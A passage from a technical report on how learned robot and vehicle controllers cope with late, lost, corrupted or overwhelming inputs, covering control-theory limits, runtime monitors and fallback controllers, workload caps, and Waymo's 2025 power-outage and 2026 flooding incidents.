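The constants a and b describe how sensitive a model is to old images and to pauses in a given task. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, they are 0.33 and 0.32. With 100 ms of latency and synchronous execution, image staleness doubles from two steps to four, and the robot pauses for two steps after every five actions. This gives λ = 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 1.46, so a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second with this latency is about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 metres per second without it.

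For π0.5, these predictions were typically off by 5.7 percentage points. The method worked less well for GR00T N1.7, where some of the fitted constants were negative, which would mean that older images or longer pauses help. Wen and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's sensitivity to where the target starts.

They also used the method to choose settings for four combinations of computer and network. The table shows π0.5's measured success in the simulated bowl task with the best settings for each combination and the plate moving at 0.075 metres per second.

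| Computer and connection | Latency | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Separate graphics card over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G, at most five requests a second | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Computer on the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Server over a slow cloud connection | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The shared server responds faster than the robot's own computer but gives a slightly lower success rate, because the robot can't request new actions as often. Average latency alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them. Each test assumes a fixed network delay, but in an input flood, latency can jump from one request to the next, and a robot may run out of planned actions.

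### Delayed and dropped commands

In LIBERO-MOR, delaying commands did more harm than dropping them for all seven models. When every command arrived one, three or five steps late, the models retained an average of 47.7% of their clean success, and at five steps they retained only 16–45%. When the simulator replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the commands with zero, they retained an average of 70.2%.

Chen and colleagues did not match delay and dropout in strength. A delay affects every command, while the strongest dropout setting drops only one in five. Dropout might do more harm than delay if the simulator delayed commands by one step and dropped 60% of them. Some of the 30% loss under dropout may also come from the unexplained decline that affects many disturbed runs in this benchmark, which would mean that dropping commands did very little harm.

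Delaying commands can be worse than losing them. After a dropped command, the next camera image shows where the robot is, and the model can correct the error. When every command is late, the image doesn't yet show the effect of commands already on their way, so the model may correct the same error twice. For the same reason, the one-variable plant becomes unstable when every measurement is two steps late, although it can recover from losing most of its measurements if the rest arrive on time.

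The objects in LIBERO-MOR are mostly stationary, yet its delays did far more harm than Wen and colleagues found with nearly stationary targets, probably because the robot in LIBERO-MOR kept moving on old commands. In Wen and colleagues' synchronous tests, the robot stood still while the model computed, so the image still showed its true position when the new actions began. A developer who knows about a delay can compensate by skipping the actions whose time has passed, as lazy and continuous execution do.

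### Trials on small cars

Physical tests of lost and late inputs are rare. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested a small wheeled robot that follows a marked track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network turns each camera image into a target point on the road, and a simple controller steers toward it. Each setting had ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of disruption.

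Delaying frames cut the frame rate by 75.4%, and dropping frames cut it by 74.8%. In both cases the steering command moved by less than 0.1 from its normal average, compared with 0.72 when the researchers changed the network's output directly. The late and lost frames seem almost harmless by comparison.

This result is hard to interpret because the steering measure compares each command with the average command in normal driving. If a car keeps steering straight ahead because its latest image is old, the command stays close to that average even when the track has begun to bend. A better measure would be the car's distance from the centre of the track, or whether it left the track.

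Low speed also helped. At 30 frames a second, the robot travels 3 to 7 cm between images. With three-quarters of the frames missing, it travels 13 to 27 cm, which may be acceptable on a gentle curve. A car at 30 mph would travel 1.8 metres between images at the reduced rate. Nguyen and colleagues report that their vehicles were unstable above 3 metres per second even without an attack, so experiments on these platforms can't show what happens at higher speeds.

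Software on the robot paused or discarded frames to imitate a busy network. This makes the tests repeatable but omits effects such as the time a radio takes to reconnect. In about 2% of trials, dropped frames caused a timeout that activated the emergency safety protocol.

During an adversarial image attack, a robot's processing time rose by 3,360% and its frame rate fell by 68.5% because its own computer was also calculating the attack on its camera images. This result does not show that the altered images themselves are slower to process. If they were prepared on another computer, they might take no longer to process than normal images.

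### How much loss a control loop can survive

The control theorists Claudio De Persis and Pietro Tesi developed a theory of how much denial of service a control loop can survive. It makes no assumption about why readings are lost or whether an attacker chooses the moment. It only limits the outages in any period of length t:

number of outages ≤ η + t/τ

total outage time ≤ κ + t/T

The first limit concerns frequency, with at most one outage per time τ in the long run. The second concerns duration, with at most a share 1/T of the time lost. The constants η and κ allow for bursts. If the deviation shrinks at rate ω₁ when readings arrive and grows at rate ω₂ when they don't, the loop is stable if:

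1/T + Δ/τ < ω₁ ÷ (ω₁ + ω₂)

Here Δ is the longest time between attempts to send a reading. It appears because the controller may have to wait up to Δ for the next attempt after each outage ends. Many short outages can therefore do more harm than one long outage of the same total length.

In the one-variable plant, the deviation halves when a reading arrives and grows by a factor of 1.2 when the reading is lost and the controller sends zero. The rates of decay and growth are the absolute values of the factors' logarithms, 0.69 and 0.18 per step. If lost readings have no after-effect, the deviation shrinks in the long run as long as the plant loses less than 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.18) = 79% of its readings. For example, losing three in every four multiplies the deviation by 1.2³ × 0.5 = 0.86 per cycle, while losing four in every five makes it grow slowly, by a factor of 1.04 per cycle.

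The frequency of outages matters if each one lasts one step longer than it otherwise would, for example because the sensor has to reconnect. Suppose that, without these extra steps, outages remove half of the readings. If they remove five in a row every ten steps, the extra step raises the loss to 60%, and the plant still settles. If they remove every second reading, the extra steps remove the rest, and the controller receives nothing.

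A loop that settles in the long run can still leave its safe range before it settles. In the earlier example, the plant did so after four lost readings in a row. Even with such a burst, the long-run share of lost readings can be tiny if thousands of good readings follow. The stability condition allows for the burst through the constant κ, so a safety requirement needs its own limit on the length of each outage.

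The 79% limit also assumes that the controller can always correct strongly enough. If its command can't exceed 0.15 and two of every three readings are lost, a plant that starts at 0.5 leaves its safe range on the fifth step. Robots and cars also have limits on torque, braking and steering, so a tolerance calculated without those limits would be too high.

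## Monitors, workload limits and fallback controllers

Some controllers tolerate only a few lost or wrong readings, so engineers add safeguards that act before there are too many. Monitors raise an alarm, workload limits cap the computation an input can cause, and simpler controllers take over from the learned one.

### A monitor, a switch and a trusted controller

Simplex is the standard design for run-time assurance. The learned controller normally operates the plant while a monitor checks whether this is still safe. If it isn't, a switch hands control to a fallback controller simple enough to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. For example, a car's fallback might only be able to brake in its lane.

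A fallback can keep the plant safe only from certain states, which form its recoverable region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a switching rule based on this region. At each step, the monitor predicts where the learned controller's command will take the plant, and switches to the fallback if that state is outside the region. In the one-variable plant with commands limited to 0.15, the region is |x| ≤ 0.75, so the monitor switches when |1.2x + u| is above 0.75. It then waits for a minimum period, the dwell time, before switching back, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each is stable by itself.

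This rule catches bad commands but not bad readings. Suppose x is 0.7 but the sensor reports 0.1. The learned controller sends −0.07. The monitor predicts a next state of 0.05 and accepts the command, but the plant moves to 0.77, from which it can't recover. The monitor must therefore also check whether the readings are plausible.

### How much time the monitor has

A fallback helps only if it takes over early enough:

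detection time + switching time < time until recovery becomes impossible

Suppose the plant with the limited command is at 0.5 when its readings stop. Suppose also that the learned controller then sends zero and the fallback has its own working sensor. As shown earlier, the plant can recover after two lost steps but not after three, so detection and switching together can take at most two steps. If the monitor needs two steps to raise an alarm and the switch needs one more, the fallback takes over too late.

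The delay the plant can tolerate before the fallback takes over depends on the state. It is eleven steps from x = 0.1 and zero from x = 0.65. A wrong command leaves less time than a missing one. If a false reading makes the learned controller push outward as hard as it can from x = 0.5, x reaches 0.75 after one step and 1.05 after two.

An engineer who can't make detection faster can keep the plant further from the states it can't recover from. If detection and switching take three steps, the plant can still recover from lost readings as long as |x| was at most 0.43 when the readings stopped. This limits the learned controller to a smaller range of states.

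### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Most monitors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The table lists four common kinds.

| Score | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Compares the input, or a network's internal description of it, with training examples | Familiar-looking readings that are wrong |
| Model disagreement | Compares the outputs of several separately trained networks | Mistakes that all the networks share |
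| Prediction error | Compares each reading with a forecast based on earlier ones | Slow drift |
| Timing | Checks the age of each reading, the length of queues and whether commands are on time | Wrong readings that arrive on time |

A high score doesn't prove that the controller will fail, since an unfamiliar input can be harmless. Gu and colleagues note that a flood can slow the system down while leaving its output correct, so timing needs a separate check. Running several networks to measure their disagreement also adds computation, which makes an overload more likely.

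### Setting the alarm threshold

A false-alarm rate that looks low for single frames can be far too high for a machine that runs all day. If a monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of normal frames and the camera delivers ten frames a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If each false alarm triggers an emergency stop, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes a collision, the monitor would cause a collision about every 28 hours.

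Engineers therefore record the highest score in each of many normal runs and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. If the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum from 99 runs, the next normal run has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, by the conformal argument described earlier.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured both false alarms and detection delay in a closed loop. Its monitor works with two VLA models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7. Each time the model makes a new plan, the monitor measures how much the model's internal description of the camera image has changed since the last plan. It raises an alarm when this change exceeds 0.9 times the highest score in 20 normal runs. The table gives results for 200 clean runs and 1,000 runs in which blur or fog began partway through.

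| | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs with a false alarm | 26.5% | 12.5% |
| Disturbed runs with an alarm before the disturbance | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Disturbed runs with a first alarm once it had begun | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| Disturbed runs with no alarm | 0.1% | 24.6% |
| Average delay, in plans | 0.13 | 0.74 |

If the test runs had come from the same conditions as the 20 calibration runs, about one clean run in 21 would have scored higher than every calibration run. The actual rates are higher, probably because of the factor of 0.9 and because the calibration runs covered only five of the ten tasks. GR00T's monitor raised an alarm in only about 31% of the motion blur and fog runs.

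The delays would be somewhat longer in practice. Every disturbance in the test began exactly when the model was making a new plan, but the robot carries out eight actions between plans. If a lamp fails just after the model has taken an image, the monitor cannot detect the failure until the robot finishes those actions. Like other monitors that compare successive readings, this one can miss a gradual change.

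The false-alarm rate of 26.5% did little harm here because the alarm only makes the model start adjusting itself. Success on clean inputs stayed within one percentage point of normal. The same rate would be unacceptable if the alarm triggered an emergency stop.

### Relying on predictions when a sensor looks wrong

A controller can ignore a suspicious reading and act on a prediction instead. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change after each action. If the model's error in reconstructing an image is at least five standard deviations above its usual level, the controller rejects the image and uses the predicted state. When it next accepts an image, it realigns its internal state with that image.

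On a simulated four-lane road, this method scored higher than the original controller, a noise filter and another robust world model under all five kinds of corruption. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested other ways to decide which images to reject. With 75% of the frames corrupted, the controller scored 572 under random pixel noise when a network trained to recognise that noise rejected the images, but −578 under glare. When images were rejected based on how unexpected they were under the world model, it scored 242 under noise and 100 under glare. Scores varied widely between runs, but the results suggest that a monitor trained on one fault can work poorly on others.

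Predictions drift, so this method only gains time. If the sensor of the limited one-variable plant fails at x = 0.5 and the controller continues with an estimate that is wrong by 0.01, the error grows by 20% per step and the plant stays recoverable for 23 steps. With a starting error of 0.1, it stays recoverable for 11 steps. If the controller sends zero instead, it stays recoverable for only two. The first two figures hold only if the model of the plant is exact and there are no outside pushes.

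A controller with several sensors can drop those with the most surprising readings. The method tests each sensor separately, then removes them starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination that best matches the prediction. During training, the researchers hid random sensors so that the model learned to work without them. At least one sensor always worked in their tests, so the results don't apply to a fault that affects every sensor.

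### Restoring the image

Another option is to clean up the image before the controller uses it. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026), Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, using pairs of clean and corrupted images. The table shows success rates in percent, without and with restoration. Meta-World is a second simulated benchmark.

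| Images | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Random pixel noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
| Black lines over half the image | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
| Black lines over a fifth of the image | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

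Restoration almost completely removed the effect of the black lines on π0.5, but it made mild pixel noise more harmful. It also lowered SmolVLA's score on clean images by 10 or 11 points. SmolVLA's average gain over the five corruptions on Meta-World was about 10 points, so keeping restoration always on would help only if more than half of all runs had corrupted images. For π0.5, it would help if more than about 3% did. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest using restoration only after a monitor detects corruption. The benefit would then depend on the monitor's errors.

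These gains may not carry over to other faults or scenes, because the restoration network was trained on the same five corruptions and tasks used in the test. The network fills in a black square with a prediction of what the square hides. That prediction may be correct if the scene was in the training data, but the network could also show an empty table where there is an object it was never trained on. Restoration adds 10–50 ms per image, which is small for a VLA model but could use up a driving pipeline's entire 33 ms budget.

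### Adapting during the run

Lee and colleagues' monitor activates SALT, a method that adjusts the model while the robot is working. SmolVLA plans 50 actions at a time, carries out eight and then makes a new plan. The 42 unused actions cover the same period as the start of the new plan. If the lights go out between the two plans, the old one still contains the actions the model chose from well-lit images. SALT slightly changes some of the model's weights to bring the new plan closer to the old one, then generates the new plan again. It repeats this process for every later plan.

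Across five kinds of blur and fog, SALT raised the average success rate on ten long LIBERO tasks from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T. On a physical arm running SmolVLA, tested on three tasks under four disturbances, SALT raised the number of completed trials from 21 of 240 to 47 of 240. Most trials still failed, whereas the arm completed 30 of 60 without a disturbance.

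SALT also lowered success in some cases:

| Case | Without SALT | With SALT |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T, spatial tasks, Gaussian blur | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| SmolVLA, object tasks, fog | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA, spatial tasks, fog | 74.5% | 72.0% |
| SmolVLA, long tasks, fog from the start | 39.0% | 35.0% |

Each figure comes from 200 runs, so most of these drops could be due to chance. However, the likely explanation for the last row is that if the image is bad from the start, the model never makes a plan from a clean one, so SALT has nothing reliable to learn from. In that case, SALT made almost no difference over all five corruptions (32.5% without it and 32.9% with it). Lee and colleagues also note that SALT can't correct a plan that has become wrong, for example because someone moved the target object.

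In the same experiment, corruption that began earlier in a run caused more failures. Without SALT, SmolVLA succeeded in 33.5% of runs when the corruption began a tenth of the way through and in 53.9% when it began three-quarters of the way through. SALT helped more with early corruption, raising the success rate by 16.5 percentage points compared with 8.6 for late corruption, because it had more time to adapt.

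Each adjustment makes the robot wait. On a data-centre graphics card, SmolVLA took 559 ms to produce a plan with an adjustment, compared with 135 ms normally. The delay does little harm when objects are stationary, but a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second would travel 5.6 cm in 559 ms, more than the roughly 3 cm of error allowed in the bowl task described earlier.

### Adding a conventional correction

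Some designs have no switch and keep a conventional controller running alongside the learned part. Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, tested this on a small drone that has to land despite ground effect, the extra lift near a surface. A network predicts the disturbing force from the drone's position, speed, tilt and last thrust command. A conventional program called an extended state observer compares the drone's measured motion with its equations and estimates the part of the force that the network missed:

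total estimate = network's prediction + observer's correction

The controller then cancels the estimated total. The table shows average height errors in centimetres. The landing figures are averages of five trials, and the last column shows the typical error over a whole flight.

| Design | Normal landing | Landing beside a slope | Fast flight near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controller | 10.95 | – | 4.08 |
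| With network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| With observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| With both | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

The network had learned only from normal landings. Beside the slope, the observer reduced the harm from the network's wrong predictions, but the drone did best without the network. That difference is uncertain because there were only five landings and the combined design had a spread of about 2 cm. The fast flights give clearer evidence, because the network doubled the observer's error in those flights.

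Zhang and colleagues proved that the error of the combined design stays bounded if the network's output can't change too quickly as its input changes. They did not prove that the network reduces the error. A stricter limit on the network cut the error beside the slope to 0.63 cm but raised the normal error to 0.71 cm. Choosing the best limit would require knowing the unfamiliar conditions in advance. The observer kept the drone stable enough in fast flight to collect 30 seconds of data, and retraining the network on this data reduced the error to 0.89 cm.

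### Limiting work before it starts

A workload limit protects against overwhelming inputs without having to detect them, but only if it applies before the expensive stage. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the items entering such a stage from limits on the results leaving it. Suppose a detector produces 10,000 candidate boxes. If at most 300 may enter non-maximum suppression (NMS), NMS needs at most 44,850 comparisons. If all 10,000 enter and the software keeps only 300 results, NMS may already have made nearly 50 million comparisons.

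Limiting the number of results still helps the next stage. In the EVADE study, lowering the maximum number of boxes NMS could output from 300 to 10 cut its output under four attacks from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. Gu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that NMS became faster. Some software could stop comparing boxes once it had enough, but a common implementation finishes all the comparisons and then discards the surplus. In a model that generates text piece by piece, limits on results and limits on work have the same effect, because the model stops computing when it stops producing text.

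*TrackShield* limits the tracks and boxes that enter each matching stage of a tracker. When it detects unusual counts, it also restricts new tracks and deletes suspicious ones. The fixed limits alone cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 ms to 12.62 ms, but 79.6% of frames still missed the 50 ms deadline. With the full defence, tracking took 6.27 ms and 0.7% of frames were late. The reported figures imply that the rest of the pipeline took about 39 ms, so cutting the last 6 ms from tracking brought most frames under the deadline.

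A workload limit protects only its own stage. In a test with a tracker that also recognises objects by their appearance, recognition ran before the limit and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. An attacker can also stay just below every stage's limit and still overload the whole system. Gu and colleagues found no defence that had been tested from the first stage to the final outcome, such as a collision.

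### Choosing what to discard

A controller can usually drop older camera frames and keep the newest, but any limit on the number of detected objects risks dropping a real obstacle. Gu and colleagues note that a limit of ten boxes would discard real objects in heavy traffic. They also note that a limit tested in *TrackFlood* restored normal speed with one detector but kept only 42% of the boxes on ordinary images.

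*TrackShield* sets its fixed limits at the 99th percentile of the counts in normal frames. Each limit therefore takes effect on the most crowded 1% or so of normal frames, which is about 18 a minute at 30 frames a second. Its response to unusual counts can do more harm. On normal video, this response lowered a standard tracking score by about 1 point at a cautious setting, but from 57 to 15 at the most aggressive setting.

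When the number of boxes is limited, keeping those with the highest confidence is simple but dangerous, because a pedestrian half hidden behind a van may score lower than a false box designed by an attacker. A safer rule would first keep every object that could reach the car's path before the car can stop. A separate limit for each part of the image also prevents large numbers of boxes in one corner from crowding out objects elsewhere. The car should slow down whenever it reaches a limit, because it no longer has complete information about its surroundings.

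Limits on shared computers can also block legitimate work. In one system that sends difficult images to a server, a global limit cut the 99th-percentile delay for normal requests from 1.7 seconds to 85 ms during a flood of requests. But the server also rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from senders it couldn't identify, up from 2.8%.

### When the fallback fails

A verified fallback makes a learned controller safe only if the fallback has accurate readings, starts within its recoverable region and has a safe action available.

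A fallback controller that uses the failed sensor is affected by the same fault. If the one-variable plant's only sensor reads zero, a fallback that acts on that reading also sends zero, so switching to it changes nothing. The drone's network and observer also shared one source of position data, so the experiment doesn't test a failure of that source. A separate sensor can help even without a fallback. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, SmolVLA succeeded in 54.0% of runs when only the main camera was corrupted and in 43.9% when the wrist camera was corrupted too.

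The recoverable region can also change. If a weak battery lowers the one-variable plant's largest command from 0.15 to 0.10, the region shrinks from |x| ≤ 0.75 to |x| ≤ 0.5. A monitor that still uses 0.75 will switch too late. Similarly, a braking distance calculated for a dry road is too short on ice.

Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a drone can't switch off its motors in flight. Attackers can also trigger a stop. In one attack that Gu and colleagues review, short phrases that sounded like safety warnings made a robot halt in up to 98.3% of attempts. Even when each intervention is safe, the machine may never finish its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such safety filters mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its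 mission.

A flood of inputs can also overload the monitor, especially if it shares a processor with the learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safety checks calculated during operation may take too long on a small on-board computer. Some designs therefore use a stored safe manoeuvre if a check doesn't finish in time. Similarly, a watchdog timer switches to the fallback unless it regularly receives an all-clear signal from the monitor. The timer and the fallback need reserved computing time, or the flood will delay them too.

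## What robotaxi incidents show

A robotaxi that is unsure what to do can stop and ask a remote worker for help. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco led many Waymo cars to ask at about the same time, which overloaded this safeguard. In 2026, Waymo's cars also got stuck on flooded streets, where the difficulty was the scene itself rather than the number of requests.

### The San Francisco power failure

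A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic signals in the area went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and then wait for the answer.

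The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), draws on the city's emergency service records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals, which its cars cross without notable trouble |
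| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
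| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with robotaxis |

Reports peaked after the suspension because the waiting cars were still on the street. The 2:20 incident happened well before requests surged, so the surge can't explain every blocked road.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks, which fits the remainder. KQED's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be the number of stops.

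The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, spending over two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. Six months earlier, during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

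### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests and says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. A spokesperson also blamed poor local connectivity, in remarks that LightSource republished. Waymo's later filing attributes the slow answers to the number of requests and doesn't mention connectivity. The cause matters because extra staff can't help a car that has lost its connection.

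According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that so many cars stopped and sent requests for help after the San Francisco power outage that Waymo could not keep up. In an article carried by the Cyprus Mail, he called the outage "a shot across the bow" and said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in the same article that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

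Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars in a marked region don't need to ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also said it could bring in more staff during major incidents but gave no numbers.

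### When every car asks at once

An example with invented numbers shows why the safeguard can work for years and then fail within minutes. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars and 20 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends about one request an hour, so about ten arrive per minute. If the cars send requests independently of each other, more than 40 will arrive in the same minute only about once in ten million years.

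Now the power fails, and each car drives for an average of five minutes before it reaches a dark signal and asks for help. At first the fleet sends 120 requests a minute, three times as many as the workers can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the others send only 40 requests a minute:

cars driving = 40 answers per minute × 5 minutes = 200

cars stopped = 600 − 200 = 400

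time stopped per request = 400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes

About 350 cars have stopped within the first ten minutes. The table compares two remedies.

| Situation | Answers per minute | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 20 workers | 10 | 5 | 30 seconds |
| Outage, 20 workers | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Outage, 40 workers | 80 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Outage, 20 workers, a quarter as many requests | 29 | 15 | 30 seconds |

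Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 still leaves a third of the fleet stopped, and the company would need at least 55 workers to clear the queue. If the cars sent a quarter as many requests, the original 20 workers could clear it. This supports Waymo's decision to let cars proceed without sending a request during a regional outage. However, the cars then lose a worker's check when junctions are most chaotic, so Waymo would need evidence that they cross safely without it when the traffic lights are out.

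The example leaves out traffic, which can make the queue worse. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

Tests of one car at a time would miss this failure. A tester could send a car to 10,000 dark signals, see it wait 30 seconds each time and conclude that the safeguard works. Statistical bounds from independent runs would miss it too, because they apply to a single run, not to 600 simultaneous runs that share 20 remote workers. A simulation of the fleet could reveal the problem, but only if it included those workers and an event that affects many cars at once.

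In this report's terms, the outage was an input flood for the remote staff. Each car faced a situation that its designers had anticipated, but so many cars faced it at once that the staff were overloaded. Neither of Waymo's accounts describes an overload of the cars' own computers.

A second operator, the Chinese company Baidu, had a mass stoppage in April 2026, when at least a hundred of its robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Semafor gives no cause, so it is unclear whether those cars were also waiting for help.

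### What the California agencies decided

In December 2025, the CPUC and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, said they were looking into the outage. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. They found that the reply addressed their question and approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the outage as an example. Staff ruled that such objections were outside their authority and that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV.

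In September, CPUC commissioner Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed rules on permits, airports and the disclosure of operating areas. It has no section on the outage. Neither CPUC document determines why the cars stopped or whether Waymo's changes would prevent a repeat.

The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways in November 2026. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency cited cars that entered a construction zone and one that tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

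### Cars on flooded streets

Water on the road is closer to unfamiliar input than to an input flood, because the car has to judge how deep the water is and whether to enter.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded road and was swept into flowing water, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars. It told the federal road safety regulator that the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and said it was working on further software safeguards.

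Later that month, cars got stuck in Atlanta even though the first measures were in place. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a passenger whose car got stuck three times on one trip. Once it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Another time it chose the lane with deeper water while cars in the next lane were getting through. Waymo said the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. A restriction that relies on such alerts fails when they come late, and it would not cover flooding from a burst water main. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about that case.

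On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had more rain than on any 18 November since 1918. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, but the mayor said at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff managed to move her car into the right-hand lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m.

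These repeats show that the measures taken since May had not eliminated the problem. Determining whether the measures reduced it would require knowing how many flooded streets the cars encountered and avoided before and after they were introduced. A stopped car is also harder to interpret than one that drives into deep water. It may have misjudged the water, or it may have been right to stop but had nowhere safe to wait.

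Five days later, Waymo took the simpler precaution of suspending its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the cars off the road works whether the weak point is the cameras, the learned model or the remote staff, but only if the company can foresee the danger, as it can with a forecast storm but not with a substation fire.

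### What the records leave out

Much of the evidence about the outage comes from Waymo. At a CPUC conference in January 2026, the company declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company released the total three weeks later, but the city still had no access to data on where each stop happened or how long it lasted.

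The city's records have gaps too. SFMTA believes its figures are too low because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four. Public videos are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to film a stalled car than one that crosses a junction normally.

Missing exposure figures make it hard to calculate a failure rate. Dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 crossings gives about 23 stops per 100 dark-signal crossings, but many of the stops may have been unrelated to the signals. Waymo notes that the total includes ordinary traffic delays and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Its filing also doesn't give the number of requests, the usual waiting time or how many such stops occur on a normal Saturday.

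The learned controller's share of the fault is also uncertain. Waymo's accounts leave open whether a car requested confirmation because a trained model had low confidence or because a fixed rule required it. Better training might reduce requests caused by low confidence, but if a rule required them, the model may have read every signal correctly, and the rule and the staffing would be at fault. To distinguish these cases, an investigator would need to know what triggered the request at each stop, when the answer came and what the car would have done without it.

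## What standards and regulators require

A regulator certifies a system by deciding that the evidence is good enough for a defined use. This is different from the mathematical certificates described earlier. An airline can't fly with the ACAS Xu networks just because there are proofs about them, and a regulator can approve a learned function that has no proof.

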